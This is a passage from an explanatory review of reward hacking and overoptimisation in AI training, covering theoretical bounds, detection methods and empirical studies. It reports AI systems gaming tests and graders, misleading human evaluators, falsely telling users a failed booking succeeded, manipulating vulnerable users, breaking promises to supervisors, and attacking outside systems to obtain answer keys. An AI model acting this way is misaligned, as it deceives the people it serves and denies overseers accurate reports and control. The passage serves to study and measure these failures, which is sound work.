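*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) takes up that question. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's. The invented best-of-n policy in the table is overoptimised at d = 3, but by this definition it counts as reward hacking only beyond d = 4.

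Under these assumptions a trainer can guarantee an improvement. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

The χ² divergence also measures how far a policy has moved. The subtracted term is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can contribute to the proxy's gain. Suppose the proxy has gained 0.9 and χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375. With a correlation of 0.4, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee any rise. A proxy that correlates more closely with the true reward can therefore be optimised further before this guarantee is lost.

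The χ² divergence also closes the loophole in the heavy-tailed example. It is about 100,000 when 1% of answers score above 1,000, and about 100 million when one in 100,000 scores above a million. From the first case to the second, χ² grows while the KL divergence shrinks, because χ² depends on the square of how much more common an answer has become.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting the χ² divergence between the two policies in both the situations they reach and the actions they take, since a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a language model, and it improved on the base policy in all four. To use the guarantee, though, a trainer has to know the reward signal's correlation with the true reward. If evaluators share a blind spot, a correlation estimated from their judgements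 will be too high.

### The case for expecting catastrophe

The most pessimistic theorem is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper compares a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes with two baselines. The first is an agent that acts at random, which achieves little but does little harm. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward. Its result is far worse, because it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted. The paper calls a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines' results.

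One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. A capable agent could loosen the limits and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Developers can patch any such failure once they know about it, but there are too many possible failures to work through in advance.

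The theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain. In simplified form,

information needed ≥ (1/a) × D

where a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures, in bits, how much better than an arbitrary outcome the result has to be. The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible. Pointing the agent to one good outcome isn't enough, and the proxy has to rank good outcomes highest in every set of possibilities the agent might face.

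If the safety threshold is 0.5 and arbitrary outcomes are worth about 0.001, D is roughly 4 bits. With a at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be much larger, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, so the theorem doesn't show how close current systems are to the limit.

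It also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But reward models are useful because they generalise from the examples people have judged to similar ones. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of groups would still be enormous. Real reward models generalise to a degree somewhere between these extremes, and the strength of the argument depends on how much.

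This model and the one from Aouad and colleagues are similar in structure but lead to very different expectations, mainly because they make different assumptions about outputs that nobody has judged. Aouad and colleagues assume that such an output is worth as much on average as the starting policy's answers. Optimising harder than the data supports then brings no further gain, and value falls only if the proxy is badly calibrated. Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary outcome is much worse than doing nothing, so a capable agent that moves beyond familiar situations will probably cause harm. The first assumption seems reasonable for a chatbot that picks among its own typical answers, while the second fits an agent that can change its surroundings in ways its designers never considered.

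Marklund and colleagues prove that some optimisation is worthwhile even on the pessimistic model. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy, optimised a limited amount, beats the uninformed baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimisation that is.

### Stopping in time

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, a penalty increased the proxy reward but not the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

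Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop, which they can in principle calculate from the formulas. Under the best-of-n formula, R/d falls in a straight line as d grows, so two measurements of true quality are enough to find α and β. In the invented case, gains of 0.4375 at d = 0.5 and 0.75 at d = 1 correctly put the peak at d = 2. But if measurement error raises the second gain to 0.80, the predicted peak moves to d ≈ 3.2. The developer would then draw more than 60,000 answers instead of 147, and the true gain would be 0.66 instead of 1. A useful forecast therefore needs precise measurements of true quality, which are hardest to get where evaluators can't check the work.

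Statistics from the training run are not a reliable guide to the quality of a model's output. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor accuracy at predicting preferences showed which models wrote better summaries. The true reward can also decline suddenly. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments with games and simulated tasks in which it rose along with the proxy and then collapsed.

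Developers can also refresh the reward model with new comparisons as the policy changes. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, replacing the reward model once, halfway through, would raise the gain from about 1.4 to 2.3. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but didn't test it, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of refreshes. Marklund's theorem doesn't apply to a reward that developers keep updating, and Marklund and colleagues consider updating one of the more promising ways to avoid the outcome they describe.

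Ensembles and pessimistic rewards are meant to make the proxy reward more conservative. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on similar data, whose scores tend to differ on unfamiliar answers. If three models score one answer 5, 5 and 1 and another 4, 4 and 4, the second has the higher average, and its lead is larger if the trainer uses the lowest score instead. A pessimistic reward subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so an answer rated 5 with a margin of 3 counts for less than one rated 4 with a margin of 0.5.

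Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one study that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate can succeed where one trained on the ordinary estimate fails, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of answer.

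These methods correct the overconfident scores that can make answer quality fall, rather than level off, as optimisation continues. But models that learned from the same people will share those people's biases, so their agreement makes a biased reward look trustworthy. Pessimism about unfamiliar answers also discourages those that are better than anything in the data.

### A warning sign during training

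Another approach is to watch for the moment when the score starts to reward the wrong thing. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite a model's answer in two ways and have the judge score it again. Some rewrites change only the format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. Others alter the content and keep the format. The test then calculates

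G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

where each effect is the average drop in score over five rewrites. If removing the bullet points costs an answer 3 points and weakening its content costs 1, G is 0.75. The test flags anything above about 0.6. G is only a rough indicator, because a rewrite can also raise the score. In one of the paper's own examples the content effect is negative and G comes to 1.6, although it is supposed to stay between 0 and 1.

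Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other flags right answers with invalid reasoning. In one experiment, they trained models to summarise posts, using GPT-4 as the judge. The correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the system raised an alarm at the fourth checkpoint. Across all their experiments, the warning typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

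On 1,200 human-labelled answers, the system caught 78.6% of gaming cases, and 74.2% of its alarms were correct. Acting on the alarms, for instance by penalising format or switching judges, raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers from 52.1% to 60.4%.

On its own, the stress test caught only 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of cases of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations, because these don't depend on format. The correlation detector caught about 70% of them, but only because human raters recognised them as bad. The system can therefore alert developers when a model judge has diverged from human raters, but not when the raters themselves have become less accurate. Akter and colleagues also validated the system only for judges that stay fixed during training.

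### What would settle the dispute

The formulas describe how the proxy model's score diverges from the gold model's, but the gold model can also misjudge an answer. Gao and colleagues print some answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, best-of-n selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 draws it selected a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000 draws it selected a pothole, which is also wrong, but the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge.

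Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out mistakes in the gold labels, and that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. Their gold and proxy models all had the GPT-3 architecture, so the proxies may have shared some of the gold model's errors. If they did, real quality could start to fall before the gold reward does.

A better test would use tasks that evaluators must judge quickly but experts can check thoroughly afterwards, such as long research reports or changes to a large program. Researchers would train a reward model on the quick human judgements, use the experts' checks to measure quality early in training, and publish the KL divergence at which they expect quality to peak. They would then train well past that point. They would repeat this with different numbers of comparisons to test the rule from Aouad and colleagues. To test the warnings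 from Marklund and colleagues, they would also repeat it with more capable models and with agents that can change the systems they work on.

If verified quality peaked near the predicted point each time, developers would have good reason to trust a KL budget set in advance. If the peak came earlier as models became more capable, or if verified quality collapsed while evaluators' approval kept rising, a budget based on weaker models would be unsafe for stronger ones.

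## Whether training teaches models to aim at the evaluator

Most of the experiments on overoptimisation used one model to stand in for human judgement. They show that training can make a score diverge from the quality it is meant to measure, but not that ordinary training produces systems that win people's approval without doing the task. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and about whether models only pick up habits that please their evaluators or learn to work out what an evaluator will reward and pursue that instead of the task.

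### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test with human evaluators. They trained language models on two tasks with known answers so they could compare the evaluators' approval with correctness.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments and another that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. The second task used programming problems, and the reward was the crude check on the two easiest tests, whose results had resembled students' verdicts.

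People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
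|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first setting, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

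The evaluators tried at least as hard on the later outputs. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three settings, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Before training, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students evaluating them had to rely on their own tests. In one comparison, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the program written before training passed 58.3%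 of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. The problem therefore came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### What a check of the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran this work to build on it, and found that their trained models each gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They describe the likely cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

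The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

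They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in what the models learned.

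The correction's implications for misleading people are less clear. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the human study. They no longer found reward rising while accuracy fell, but a model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still have become more persuasive in its wrong answers.

Even so, the rise in accuracy would matter a great deal to someone relying on approval. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct answers, and their approval of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in Wen's study. If accuracy stays at 49%, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 65% to 55%. If accuracy rises to 72%, that share rises to 77%, even though each wrong answer is more likely to be approved.

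The programming result is more reliable, though the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain this model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replied that many popular training tools shorten texts in this way, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither the shortening nor the withheld story, and that judges in the earlier studies it followed had other help in deciding whether an argument was right.

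The human results still show that a flawed reward can make wrong answers more convincing to people, even people with the passage in front of them. The results don't show how often a competent developer would create the same conditions. Because Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both models at once, neither study tests a policy that has the information when the evaluator doesn't, which is the case that matters most when evaluators can't check the work.

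Two other studies of preference training point in different directions. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% but also made misleading language more common. On political questions, evasive wording, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all increased by between 4% and 10%. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies faking, in which a model answers a harmful request with something that sounds harmful but is wrong. It compares six public checkpoints and finds no significant difference in faking between models trained by imitation and models trained with DPO. However, faking of this kind is different from persuading someone to accept a mistake, and six checkpoints are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

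### Ratings from users

The evidence that training teaches models to aim at the evaluator is stronger when the ratings come from users. A user has more reason than a paid evaluator to enjoy agreement, because the user may be judging a reply about their own plans, beliefs or feelings, while a paid evaluator usually judges an answer to somebody else's question. Paid evaluators can favor agreement too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic, in which evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

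OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

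The update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. But the company's offline tests showed no problem and users in a trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it.

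The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured how pleased users were in the short term. If users enjoy flattery, a model that flatters them will do well on both. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one task, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users asked a chatbot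 therapist to support a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it.

Most real users presumably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging harmful habits, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users did. The model learned to recognise those users from details about their character, encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A small minority can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. In an invented example, the 2% give honest advice an average rating of 0.2 and encouragement a rating of 1, while the other 98% give honest advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.2. The average rating is 0.788 if the model advises everyone honestly and 0.216 if it encourages everyone. It is highest, at 0.804, if the model encourages only the 2%. A developer would see the average rating rise by only 0.016 over honest advice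 for everyone, and someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they entirely missed the model that targeted 2% of users.

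Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning in private. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer searching that reasoning for an admission of manipulation would rarely have found one.

No real users took part, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They also explain that paid evaluators should be harder to exploit, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it and so can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Carroll, who co-led this study, also advised the team that challenged Wen's study. Chandna's team question how far standard training with paid evaluators misleads people, but they don't dispute that training on user ratings has done so in practice.

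### Detecting a model that aims at the grade

A model can please evaluators without having any concept of an evaluator. If flattering answers earn more reward, training makes them more common, much as it made mentions of goblins more common in ChatGPT's answers. But some models now write about their evaluators. Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model that, during training, noticed what a set of tests checked, planned a program that would pass them without doing the work, and concluded "Let's hack." METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models cheated on its tasks even though, when asked, they showed they knew users wouldn't want this.

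Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the evaluator that scores it) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model's behaviour usually doesn't reveal whether it is reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model acts the same way as one that aims to do what the developer wants.

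The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts about a world in which graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. Neither style is better.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

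If each copy writes in the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader. The opposing preference matters because in early trials with only one preference, models assumed that all parties shared it. The researchers used training documents instead of a note in the prompt because models often recognise such a note as a test and choose the answer they think will look good.

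They first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Next they applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the grader's influence grew as training went on. The control, the balance between users, company leadership and European law, changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to anything they had read about.

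In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped what the grader rewards with what the leaders want.

| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
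|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 early in training and by 68 late in training. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so most of the difference came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. After reading those, it kept its promise 91% of the time, and a tester who saw only that result might have concluded that the model was honest.

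This is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. On two of the four main sets of programming tasks, the increase was small and sometimes uncertain. Training on fictional documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that fitted the results. Since the run included no safety training, the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

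### How far the habit spreads

Højmark and colleagues used the same method on two models whose training had rewarded cheating. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on programming tasks that they could pass by rewriting the tests, and both learned to do so. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to rewrite them.

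A broader habit could include worse behaviour than cheating. The main evidence for this comes from Anthropic's experiments, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, in which models learned to cheat and then became more deceptive. Outsiders can't examine the Anthropic models and training tasks used, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with public models, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

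When the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. When only earlier training documents described the loopholes, two of the four learned to cheat. The wider misbehaviour was uneven. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of trials designed to elicit misbehaviour, but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three other tests.

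Golechha and colleagues also found that models trained with the KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem more often than without it. A developer who relied on reading that reasoning would have caught less of the cheating.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on mostly harmless cheating went on to cheat in ways that caused serious harm and required evading oversight. The models may have detected that they were being tested, so it is harder to predict what they would do in real work.

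In August 2026, Anthropic described a much larger experiment. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew a model could exploit. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in training. In simulated security tests, it also attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which the starting checkpoint never did. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give dangerous advice if a grader seemed to want it.

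In tests with no apparent grader and no reward for misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared to be aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Such a model is better than one with harmful aims of its own, which might act on them in any setting. But one of the researchers pointed out that ordinary alignment tests therefore revealed little of the problem.

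Anthropic considers the experiment a plausible picture of what its training might produce without its usual efforts to prevent reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows how heavily exploitable training can affect a capable model, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's released models are like.

### Why later scores become weaker evidence

If a model aims at grades, a good grade is weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that training has produced a reward-seeking model, and gives the model an honesty test that honest models pass 95% of the time. If reward-seeking models pass only 30% of the time, one pass lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to 3.4%, and three passes on independent tests lower it to about 0.35%. If reward-seeking models recognise the tests and also pass 95% of the time, the estimate stays at 10%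 after any number of passes.

The model's aims matter most where the evaluator makes mistakes, and less where it can fully check the result. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true whatever the model was trying to do. Lang and colleagues' theorem implies that training on approval can favour hiding failures even in a model with no concept of an evaluator. A model that has that concept could also look for chances to hide failures in situations that never came up in training.

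Højmark and colleagues explain why reward-seeking is also hard to train away. Developers normally correct a bad habit by adding training tasks on which it scores poorly. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well on the new tasks as an honest model would, so training has nothing to penalise. If the model is caught, it may learn only that graders penalise this behaviour in this setting. The monitor that the Qwen Team added to its training nearly eliminated detected shortcuts, but a pass rate alone can't show whether a model has stopped seeking shortcuts or has learned which ones the monitor detects.

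Reading a model's reasoning can show that it is aiming at the evaluator, but not reliably. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

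### How often current models cheat

Reward hacking drew much wider attention after July 2026, when OpenAI reported a security incident during an evaluation of its models. *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* has since collected more than 3,000 examples from real use, ranging from minor annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. These examples show that the problem exists outside laboratories, but not how common it is, because the collection doesn't count the tasks on which nobody noticed cheating.

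The AI security company Gray Swan published comparable cheating rates in December 2026 for models given 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

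The spread in cheating rates between companies suggests that training on rewards doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. Developers' choices seem to make a large difference, although the published rates don't show which choices matter.

Even low rates of cheating add up for an agent that works all day. If a model has 100 independent opportunities to cheat, a rate of 0.8% gives a 55% chance that it cheats at least once, and a rate of 4.1% gives a 98% chance.

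The figures also depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured 13 somewhat older models on a different set of tasks and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. A model that recognises a test for cheating also has a reason to behave well in it. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Its 0.8% rate could reflect a real improvement, a better ability to spot tests, or both.

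### Experiments that could decide the question

Chandna and colleagues' correction suggests a further experiment. Researchers could train four versions of the reading model, giving the story to both the policy and the reward model, to only one of them, or to neither, and then have people judge the answers under the same time limits as before. The version in which only the policy can read the story would be the most informative. A sharp rise in approval of its wrong answers would support the critics of approval, because capable models often know things that their evaluators don't. If approval of wrong answers rose only when neither model had the story, Wen's result would look more like a consequence of faulty training data.

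The experiment would also need to use current models and work that experts can check thoroughly afterwards, such as research reports or financial advice. Running one version with paid evaluators and another with real users would show how much of the danger comes from letting a model learn about the person who rates it.

AI companies could produce the most useful evidence on reward-seeking by repeating Højmark and colleagues' measurements throughout several complete training runs, including safety training, with exploitable tasks left in some runs and removed from others. They would also need to compare the results with how the models behave on real work that shows no sign of being graded, and have experts check that work without the models being able to tell. If models that score as more reward-seeking do worse on that work, developers could use the measurement to decide how far to trust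 a model's other scores. If safety training closes the gap between work that appears to be graded and work that doesn't, and the gap stays closed as models improve, much of the present worry about reward-seeking would apply to models that haven't finished training.

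## How closely high scores match real outcomes

Whatever a model's goal is, developers can test a score by comparing it with a better measure of the same work. Few have done so, because the better measure is usually slow or expensive. Some of the existing comparisons stay close to training and test whether reward models that do well on a benchmark also lead to good answers. Others examine what maintainers think of code that passed its tests, what satisfied users actually received, and whether an agent had finished the work it reported as done.

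### Reward-model benchmarks

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of answer pairs in which it prefers the better answer. This makes sense only if more accurate reward models also lead to better outputs. To find out, researchers rank several reward models twice, once by accuracy and once by the quality of the outputs they select or train. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

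ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of reward models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and reversed rankings give −1.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted covered. Each question had a pair of answers, one that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human raters found both generally accurate and relevant. The researchers then used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and separately to train that model with reinforcement learning. A larger language model scored the results against each person's list.

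| Reward model | Average accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by best-of-16 results | Rank after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

For best-of-16, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ is 0.26. After reinforcement learning they add up to 22, so ρ is 0.37. With only six reward models, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The correlations also depend heavily on one model, InternLM2 1.8B. Without it, they would be 0.7 and 0.9.

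Ma and colleagues defend the rankings as statistically robust because they measured each accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That makes each accuracy precise, but the comparison still covers only six reward models. Their benchmark did predict the results better than two earlier ones, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, and it correctly identified the best of the six. A developer who needs only one reward model may care more about finding the best one than about how the others rank.

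The scores behind the ranks depended heavily on the amount of optimisation. The small language model averaged 0.136 before any selection or training. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the average with all six reward models, to between 0.179 and 0.226. Reinforcement learning produced a much wider range, from 0.077 to 0.333. Two reward models with benchmark accuracies of about 66% and 67% lowered the policy's score, while the one with 54% more than doubled it. The researchers had turned off the KL penalty, so some of the damage may be overoptimisation, but benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of which reward models would cause it.

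Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a higher correlation with *PRMB*, a benchmark for simulated counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Reward models' ranking on PRMB had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking at picking the best of 16 replies, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The significance levels suggest that the comparison covered only about nine reward models. With so few, a single swap between two models could erase the difference between the benchmarks.

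The outcome in that study is also a proxy. Zhou and colleagues judged each selected reply by BERTScore, which measures how closely its wording and meaning resemble a counsellor's reference reply, and they acknowledge that this is a surface-level measure. The benchmark also counts counsellors' original replies as the correct choices, so a reward model that gives high scores to their style will do well on both measures. No client took part, so the correlation can't show whether the chosen replies would help anyone.

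In the same study, most of the reward models preferred the counsellor's reply to a single worse one 73% to 84% of the time. Most ranked it above four worse replies only 45% to 67% of the time. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both search among many answers, so accuracy on pairs can make a reward model look more dependable than it will be in use.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested how well a reward model's judgements survive harmless changes. They added typing errors and irrelevant links to prompts, and they reworded, lengthened or translated the answers. For each pair of answers, they calculated the reward model's confidence in the better one, σ(r(better) − r(worse)), before and after the change. Their measure of risk is

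e = average drop in confidence / standard deviation of the drop

If translation lowers confidence by 0.06 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.2, e is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. Synonym substitution and translation affected the reward models most, and the models were much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety.

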